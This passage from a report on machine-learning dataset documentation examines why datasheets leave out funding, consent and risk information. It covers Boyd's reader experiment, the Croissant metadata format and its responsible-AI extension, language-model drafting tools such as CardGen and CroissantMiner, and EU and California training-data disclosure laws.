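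But a shortage of time doesn't explain which answers are missing. Creators describe their data far more often than they name a funder, even though naming a funder takes a few seconds and describing what every column in a table means takes much longer.

### Legal exposure and trade secrets

Gebru and colleagues acknowledged in their 2020 draft that a datasheet may expose the organization behind a dataset to legal risks, including the accidental release of proprietary information. For example, a team that copied articles without permission can leave the answer blank to avoid giving the publishers' lawyers a written admission.

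Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI is a documented case of a legal constraint on disclosing funding, but it is unclear how common such constraints are. Winecoff and Bogen suggest only that practitioners "could plausibly" fear legal or public relations trouble, and they cite no study that measured this.

Legal fear is also unlikely to be the only reason people avoid sensitive questions. Product teams were more willing to answer legal and ethical questions when these were spread through the datasheet, although an admission is equally risky in any section. One of Heger and colleagues' participants hoped datasheets would make engineers less afraid of being disciplined for mishandling data, but that participant was thinking of internal documents, and a public datasheet might feel more dangerous.

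### Answers that nobody has

A team that starts its datasheet at release has to reconstruct decisions from months earlier. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite research on a "forgetting practice", in which teams record what they concluded but not why. If a benchmark's creators deleted 300 questions during testing, their files would probably show the number, but a year later nobody may remember whether the questions were ambiguous, too easy or duplicates.

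Knowledge is also lost when data passes between teams. In Heger and colleagues' study, people who had received nearly finished data often could not say how it was collected, while those who worked with rawer data struggled with the questions about labeling. Benchmark creators who reuse someone else's data face a similar problem, and outsiders such as Bandy and Vincent, who documented BookCorpus, have even less information.

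But participants in Heger and colleagues' study could probably have resolved some of their "unknown" answers by asking a coworker. Lost knowledge is also a poor explanation for missing funders, because a team usually knows who funded it.

### Questions that seem irrelevant or impossible

Creators may skip questions that do not apply. Most of Heger and colleagues' participants reasonably dismissed the questions about distribution because their data would stay inside the company. But people can misjudge which questions are relevant. Winecoff and Bogen report that practitioners often misunderstand how bias can arise in their work, and so write that it is not a concern.

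Irrelevance cannot explain most of the missing answers about consent, because Rondina and colleagues looked for them only in datasets about people.

Creators may accept that a question about risk is relevant but feel that someone else should answer it. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a review of impact statements in NeurIPS papers from 2021, which found that authors typically left it to other practitioners to identify and prevent harm, or wrote that their work had the same risks as the rest of their field. Winecoff and Bogen also found practitioners who felt unqualified to speculate about harm.

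This is a fair excuse for not predicting every misuse, but a weaker one for leaving out known limits, such as a group of people who barely appear in the data.

### Forms with no field for the answer

The forms on hosting sites probably explain why disclosure of missing values and recommended splits varies so much between sites, but people don't always fill in the fields they are given. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found information about the curators on only 21% of the non-empty Hugging Face cards they read, and about the annotators on 12%, although the template had a place for both. Curators could easily identify themselves and seldom have a reason not to. Some may have thought the account name on the page was enough, and others may never have reached that part of the template.

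### Whether people read the answers

Creators have less reason to fill in a datasheet if they think nobody will read it. One participant in Heger and colleagues' study said that most coworkers glance at the team's wiki page and then set up a meeting to ask questions. Several others trusted the code that produced a dataset more than any description of it. People who download a public benchmark usually can't arrange a meeting with its creators, so they may read the documentation more carefully, or they may just use the files.

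Yang and colleagues found that the most downloaded datasets had fuller cards, but that doesn't settle whether readers use them, because people can download a dataset without reading its card.

Boyd's dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), tested whether a datasheet changes what readers notice. The experiment also appeared as a paper in 2021. Boyd gave 23 people who worked with or were studying machine learning about 25 minutes to plan how a jewelry chain could use a set of photographs to train a face-detection system for its stores. The chain later wanted to identify repeat thieves and "suspicious behavior".

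Boyd had chosen the 171 photographs so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% appeared to show white people. A system trained on them might well work worse for everyone else. Boyd also gave 11 of the 23 participants, chosen at random, a datasheet disclosing that the source of the photographs was heavily white and male, and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to their publication. Participants thought aloud as they worked, then answered interview questions that became gradually more direct, ending with one about ethical or legal issues.

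| When participants first raised an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, before any interview question | 7 | 4 |
| During the interview | 3 | 8 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the 11 opened the datasheet. The one who did not was the only person in the study who never raised an ethical issue.

Four participants raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. One of them read that the photographs came from Photobucket, an image-hosting site, and realized that the people in them would reflect the site's users. An ordinary answer about provenance prompted this, without any warning about bias. The four participants who considered replacing the dataset all had the datasheet.

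These results are encouraging but far from conclusive. If the datasheet had made no difference, a gap at least as large as seven to four in its favor would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. Everyone without a datasheet also named an issue during the interview, so the datasheet may have worked mainly as a reminder, or as a sign that such issues were relevant to the task. The sessions took place in July 2020, during protests over the killing of George Floyd, so participants in both groups may have been unusually alert to race and policing.

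The experiment's conditions were also favorable, because Boyd wrote a thorough datasheet for the study and gave it to participants along with the data. Heger and colleagues point out that research on how people use documentation has assumed this level of quality, which only one of the 11 datasheets in their study consistently had. A datasheet full of blanks might have helped participants much less.

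Both studies date from the summer of 2020, so they can't show how people use documentation now that a chatbot can summarize it for them.

### Box-ticking

A common worry about compulsory forms is that people will fill them in to satisfy whoever asked, without thinking about the questions. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that documentation and audits can both become "box ticking instead of genuine reflection". Their NeurIPS results are consistent with this. Even papers that documented informed consent tended to discuss ethics only as far as the checklists required.

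A completed form can still give a reader very little information. These answers come from Heger and colleagues' participants, who did not have to finish the form.

| Subject of the question | Answer | What a reader still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, specific task and gap | For training a named model | What the model does, and what earlier data lacked |
| Labels | "Yes the comments are labeled" | What the labels are |
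| Support for older versions | "Yes" | Where they are, and who will maintain them |
| Tasks to avoid | Some version of "no" | Whether the writer considered any |

All of these answers may be true, and a program that counts filled-in fields would accept them.

Readers may also trust a datasheet just because it exists. Widder (2024) observes that this kind of documentation has gained the authority of nutrition labels on food. One of Boyd's participants was at first somewhat reassured to find a datasheet, and guessed that someone had already discussed the concerns about the data. The participant went on to read it critically, but a busier reader might not have.

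A defender of datasheets can reply that a standard list of questions at least makes omissions visible. Readers of a free-form description may not notice that it never mentions a funder. An empty space under "Who funded the creation of the dataset?" is easier to notice, and readers can then ask who the funder was.

Boyd's experiment offers some indirect support for this reply. One participant joked through much of the datasheet that they did not care about the answers. They began to feel uncomfortable about using the photographs when they read that nobody had analyzed the dataset's impact on the people in it, even though the answer described no harm. A blank would have been more ambiguous, though, and neither Boyd nor Heger and colleagues tested whether readers notice blanks.

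If dataset creators delete questions they consider irrelevant, readers who do not know the original list will not notice that anything is missing. Pressure to complete the form can cause a similar problem, because creators may write "yes" or "not applicable" where they would otherwise have left a blank. Such thin answers raise the completion rate, but they can be worse for readers than blanks because they hide the omission.

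### Which explanations fit the pattern

Creators usually describe what a dataset contains, but rarely cover its funding, consent or risks. The best explanation is probably that they have little incentive to do so and that, as Heger and colleagues observed, people tend to write down what they themselves would need. Describing the contents helps the creators' own team and attracts users, while naming a funder or listing risks mainly helps other people and might put some users off. Creators could therefore omit this information without intending to hide anything. But Heger and colleagues' evidence comes from one company, and it is untested whether disclosing risks deters users.

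The other explanations fit some gaps better than others. Download pages may often leave out funders because they have no field for them, but a missing field can't explain why risks go unreported on Hugging Face, where the template had a section for them that most creators left empty. Lost knowledge is a plausible reason that reused data lacks consent information. Legal exposure could explain all three gaps, but without a measure of how often it influences creators, its importance is a guess.

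Part of this would be easy to test by looking up the papers behind datasets whose download pages list no funder. If a paper names a funder, secrecy is unlikely to explain why the download page doesn't. To learn why answers about consent and risks are missing, researchers would probably have to ask the creators soon after release, while they still remember.

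## Attempts to get the sections filled in

Researchers and lawmakers have tried three main ways to get more dataset documentation. One is a standard format that software can read and partly complete. Another is to have language models draft or score the answers. The third is to legally require AI developers to publish some of the information.

| Approach | What goes in | What comes out | Answers it can supply |
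|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable metadata | The data files, plus whatever creators enter themselves | A structured file that search engines and other software can read | Much of composition automatically. Creators must write the purpose and most of the provenance, and there is no set field for the funder |
| Drafting by language models | Usually the paper that introduced the dataset | A draft for someone to check | Purpose, composition and provenance, where the paper contains them |
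| Legal duties | A developer's records of its training data | A public summary | An outline of composition and provenance, mostly for training data |

### How a Croissant file works

A Croissant file is a text file that describes a dataset, usually without including the data. *Croissant* (2024), the paper that introduced the format, divides it into four layers. The first gives general information, such as the dataset's name and version. The second lists the files, the third describes the records in them (such as the columns of a table), and the fourth gives details for machine learning, such as which column holds the labels. The general information uses schema.org, a vocabulary that search engines can already read, so people can find a dataset whichever site it is on.

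MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), from the industry and research consortium that maintains the format, requires the dataset's name, description, license, web address, creators, publication date and files. It neither requires nor recommends naming the funder. Dataset creators could add the funder, since Croissant allows any schema.org term and schema.org has one for funders, but nothing in the specification prompts them to.

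Suppose the invented chemistry benchmark is a single table with 2,000 rows and six columns. Software could complete only part of its documentation.

| Information | Answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Number of records | 2,000 | A program counts the rows |
| Columns and data types | A question, four options and the correct letter, all text | A program reads the headings and checks the values |
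| Purpose | To test whether models can solve school chemistry problems | A person has to write it |
| Funder | A company that sells a chemistry tutoring app | A person has to write it |
| Consent | The six teachers agreed to the release of their questions | A person has to write it |

Nothing in the 2,000 rows would let a program work out the last three answers.

Answers calculated by a program can be more reliable than handwritten ones. A program that counted the names in Labeled Faces in the Wild would not have produced the two conflicting totals in the dataset's datasheet. But a correct count can still mislead. A program that counted the files in BookCorpus would have reported the full advertised total unless it also checked for duplicates.

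Sites such as Hugging Face already generate the structural part of the file. The ODI, a British nonprofit that promotes open data, helped add a similar function to CKAN, software that runs many public data portals. According to Arda and colleagues, more than 700,000 datasets have Croissant metadata, but a dataset can have this metadata without any explanation of why it was made.

Version 1.1 of the format, from January 2026, also lets creators record provenance in a form that software can follow. They can link a dataset to the one it came from, a file to the program that downloaded it, and each label to the person who chose it, along with that person's age and gender. This is much finer detail than a datasheet offers, and would let a user check whether older and younger annotators labeled the same images differently. Software can record some of these links as the work happens, but a person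 would still have to trace the source of data copied from the web years ago.

### The responsible-AI extension

The general Croissant fields leave out most of what a datasheet covers about collection and risk, so MLCommons published an extension in March 2024. To design it, Jain, Akhtar and colleagues compared eight existing formats and vocabularies, including Hugging Face's dataset cards, looked for information that Croissant lacked, and tried the new fields on sample datasets (*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, 2024).

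The result was 20 fields. More than half cover provenance, meaning how and when the creators collected the data, what they did to it afterwards, and who labeled it. Others cover biases, limitations, sensitive information and recommended uses. The uses field comes close to the datasheet's question about purpose, but doesn't cover the gap the creators wanted to fill. No field is specifically for the funder, consent or pay.

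The entry for DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, is a good example of a full answer because readers can see whose judgments the dataset represents. The creators recruited 123 raters and removed 19 for poor work. The remaining 104 were 57 women and 47 men, and the entry also gives their age groups and ethnicities.

However, 19 of the 20 fields hold free text, and the other, the collection period, holds dates. Software can therefore find the text in a dataset's bias field but cannot tell whether it is a good answer, or even whether it is about bias.

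Some of the published examples are filled in incorrectly. The field for the type of collection should contain a term such as "Surveys" or "Web Scraping", but the example for a set of satellite images in MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) gives the number and size of the images. In Jain and colleagues' example for ROOTS, a large multilingual collection of text, the entry for biases describes safety ratings of conversations, which ROOTS does not have. That entry was probably meant for DICES, another example in the same paper.

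NeurIPS made these fields compulsory for submissions in 2026, and its form, the *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, covers more than the original extension. It has space for source datasets and for activities such as filtering or labeling, along with who or what carried out each one. Under its instructions, creators should report how they paid crowdworkers, which is not in the track's hosting guidelines. Those who used a language model should give its name, version and prompting strategy. Creators should also state the legal and ethical basis for including sensitive information, and could mention consent there. The form still has no place for a funder.

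Vanschoren and colleagues say that authors may also link to a section of their paper when they can't put the information in the file. This saves them from writing the same thing twice, but software that reads the field will get only the link.

### Drafting answers with language models

The paper that introduced a dataset often contains the answers that a hosting site cannot calculate. In *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024) built an early system, CardGen, to extract them. It took a paper and the README file from the project's code and produced a full card in ordinary prose.

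CardGen answered the questions in the card's template one at a time. A language model split each question into smaller ones and chose the sections of the paper most likely to contain the answers. It then generated a tentative answer without using the paper's passages, and used that answer as a search query to find similar passages in the chosen sections. A language model wrote the final answer from those passages.

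Liu and colleagues had people compare cards describing AI models, not datasets, written by seven language models and by humans. The published scores appear to be each version's average rank among the eight, with 8 the best.

| Who wrote the card | Completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.92 | 6.66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.28 | 6.56 |
| GPT-4 | 5.99 | 6.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.24 | 4.51 |

Of the eight sources compared, people wrote the least complete but most accurate cards. GPT-3.5 filled in much more and got more of it wrong. Claude 3 Opus nearly matched people on accuracy, so better models had already reduced this trade-off by 2024. The results might have been different for dataset cards, although the system generated them in much the same way.

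CroissantMiner, the newer system from Arda and colleagues, produces a Croissant file instead of prose. It converts a paper to plain text, removes the references and sends the rest to a language model in a single prompt. The prompt defines 30 fields (10 general and the 20 from the responsible-AI extension) and instructs the model not to use outside knowledge and to leave a field empty if the paper doesn't contain the answer. A program then checks that the output has the right format.

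To test the system, Arda and colleagues needed correct answers for real papers. They chose 102 papers, mostly about popular Hugging Face datasets, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft all 30 answers for each. At least three people checked every draft answer against the paper, and the majority usually decided whether to accept it. The team used 14 of the papers for development and 88 for the final test.

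Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall score, 0.709 out of 1, and cost about 13 cents a paper. Arda and colleagues also tried four more elaborate designs, in which a model splits the work into steps or uses search tools. All four did worse than the single pass with the same model.

The table gives Sonnet 4.6's scores for the fields closest to the datasheet's questions. For most fields, a correct answer scored 1 and a partly correct one 0.5. An answer scored 0 if it was wrong or if the paper did not contain the information.

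| Information | Papers containing it (of 88) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended uses | 88 | 0.98 |
| Source of the raw data | 88 | 0.96 |
| How the creators collected the data | 88 | 0.94 |
| Limitations | 85 | 0.87 |
| Creators | 88 | 0.74 |
| Dates of collection | 24 | 0.74 |
| Who the annotators were | 38 | 0.73 |
| Biases | 68 | 0.66 |
| Sensitive information | 26 | 0.53 |
| License | 22 | 0.42 |
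| Missing data | 11 | 0.25 |

The system did best on information that every paper contained, and generally did worse on information that papers often left out. Scores for the rarest information, such as details about missing data, are based on few papers and could easily have been different. Dataset creators often put the license on the download page and leave it out of the paper. A tool that read both would probably do much better on licenses in practice, but this test would have marked as wrong any license it supplied for the 66 papers without one.

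### What drafting could add

Copying information from papers to download pages could add a lot about collection methods. All 102 papers described how the creators collected the data, compared with 53% of the download pages that Rondina and colleagues checked. Copying would add little about collection dates, which 26% of the papers and 19% of the download pages gave. The two samples contain different datasets, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap for collection methods.

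In a larger set of 602 papers, including 500 processed only by a model, the average paper contained information for 19.2 of the 30 fields. Papers on question-answering benchmarks averaged the most, at 21.0, and robotics papers the fewest, at 17.7. Drafting from papers is therefore more promising for language benchmarks than for the robotics datasets that now make up much of Hugging Face, many of which may have no paper.

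CroissantMiner can't supply the funder because none of its 30 fields is for that information. Adding a field would be easy and probably worthwhile, though it is often unclear from acknowledgments what the money paid for.

### Plausible answers without support

Arda and colleagues found that language models tend to fill in fields even when the paper has no information on the subject. Suppose the paper on the chemistry benchmark says only that six teachers wrote the questions. A draft might add that they "gave informed consent". A reader would have no reason to doubt this, but nobody knows whether it is true, so it would be more useful to leave the field blank.

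Invented information seems fairly rare. Reviewers reported a fault in 16.6% of their ratings of Sonnet 4.5's drafts, and marked 9.7% of those faults as invented information, or about 1.6% of all ratings. Incomplete answers and correct information in the wrong field were both more common. But an invented answer about consent or sensitive data could do more harm than several incomplete answers about file formats.

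Making a system more cautious can cause it to miss information. One of the four elaborate designs had to support its answers with quotations, and it deleted long answers whose quotations were not in the paper. It left 14.8% of the responsible-AI fields empty when the paper contained the information, compared with 2.4% for the single pass.

Arda and colleagues recommend that authors review the drafts and that the system flag the fields where it is least reliable. This is sensible, but their data gives some reason to doubt that reviewers will catch every error. They had people review ten of the papers again, this time starting from drafts by GPT-5.4.

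| Model | Score when reviewers started from Sonnet 4.5's drafts | Score when reviewers started from GPT-5.4's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.824 | 0.634 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.673 | 0.930 |

On the same papers, each model did far better when the reviewers had started from its own drafts. Part of this difference is harmless, since a question can have several acceptable answers and a reviewer has no reason to replace one with another. But reviewers probably also accepted some answers that they would not have written. When the researchers later audited the reviewed answers for all 102 papers, they changed 191 of 3,060, or about 6%. Authors know their datasets better than these reviewers did, but they may read less carefully when facing a deadline.

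Language models can grade answers as well as write them. Arda and colleagues used GLM-5 to grade the responsible-AI fields and compared its grades with human ones on 200 answers, including many hard cases. It matched the human consensus on 71.5% of them, about as often as two people matched each other (72.0%). In 45 of the 57 disagreements, it was more lenient than the human consensus. A conference could afford to run a grader like this on every submission, but it would probably let some thin answers through.

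Arda and colleagues also point to *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, a 2025 paper by Winata, Anugraha and colleagues that proposes automated measures of dataset quality called DataRubrics. Such scoring is limited by the documents the grader can see, so it can detect a missing or vague answer about pay, but not a false amount.

### The objection to automation

Gebru and colleagues opposed generating datasheets automatically from early on. In their 2020 draft, they accept that automation is convenient but argue that it deprives dataset creators of a chance to reflect and, as a result, change how they make the dataset.

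MLCommons takes nearly the opposite view of one kind of documentation. Its 2024 specification describes recording how people create and process a dataset as something to automate "as much as possible". The two positions are partly compatible because they concern different answers. People learn little from counting rows by hand, and a program that logs each deleted file is more reliable than a person's memory. But deciding whether a dataset is fair to the people in it takes thought, and people have less reason to do that thinking if a program writes the answer.

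CroissantMiner works from a finished paper, when the creators can no longer change how they collected the data. For the thousands of existing datasets with empty cards, a draft therefore takes away little chance for reflection. The objection is much stronger for new datasets, because a team that expects a model to write its documentation at the end has less reason to read the questions at the beginning.

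It is also unclear how much the questions make people reflect when they answer by hand. The practitioners Heger and colleagues studied rarely connected the questions with possible harm until an interviewer prompted them. If many creators would otherwise write "yes" or leave a blank, a model's draft, once checked, could help readers with little loss of reflection by the creators. A reasonable compromise would be to have software fill in counts and file details, have a model draft the answers the paper already contains, with a quotation for each, and have people write the answers about purpose, funding, consent and risk themselves.

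### Legal duties to disclose training data

Two laws require some AI developers to publish information that overlaps with a datasheet. The EU's AI Act requires companies that release general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the models' training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data.

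| Datasheet subject | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Not why creators made each dataset | How the datasets serve the AI system's purpose |
| Funding | Not covered | Not covered, although developers must state whether they bought or licensed the data |
| Composition | Types of content and approximate amounts | Types and approximate number of data points, and whether they include personal or copyrighted material |
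| Provenance | Main public datasets and websites, and any licensed, user or synthetic data | Sources or owners, collection dates, cleaning, and any use of synthetic data |

Both laws put the duty on the developer of a model, so a university team that only makes a benchmark doesn't have to publish anything. The EU summary covers training content, which leaves out a benchmark that a developer uses only for testing. AB 2013 defines training to include testing and validation by the developer, so read literally, it would also cover a benchmark that a company uses to test its own model. But it requires only a high-level summary of the datasets, so readers might learn little about any one benchmark.

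The AI Act has a separate documentation duty for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, and it covers data used for testing as well as training. Developers prepare this documentation for regulators and do not have to publish it, so it would not help someone choosing a benchmark. Jain and colleagues designed part of the responsible-AI extension with the Act's rules on training data in mind.

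A missing EU summary may not be a breach, because companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before the duty took effect in August 2025. AB 2013 allows developers to give the number of data points as a general range, so even a page that complies may be much less precise than a good datasheet.
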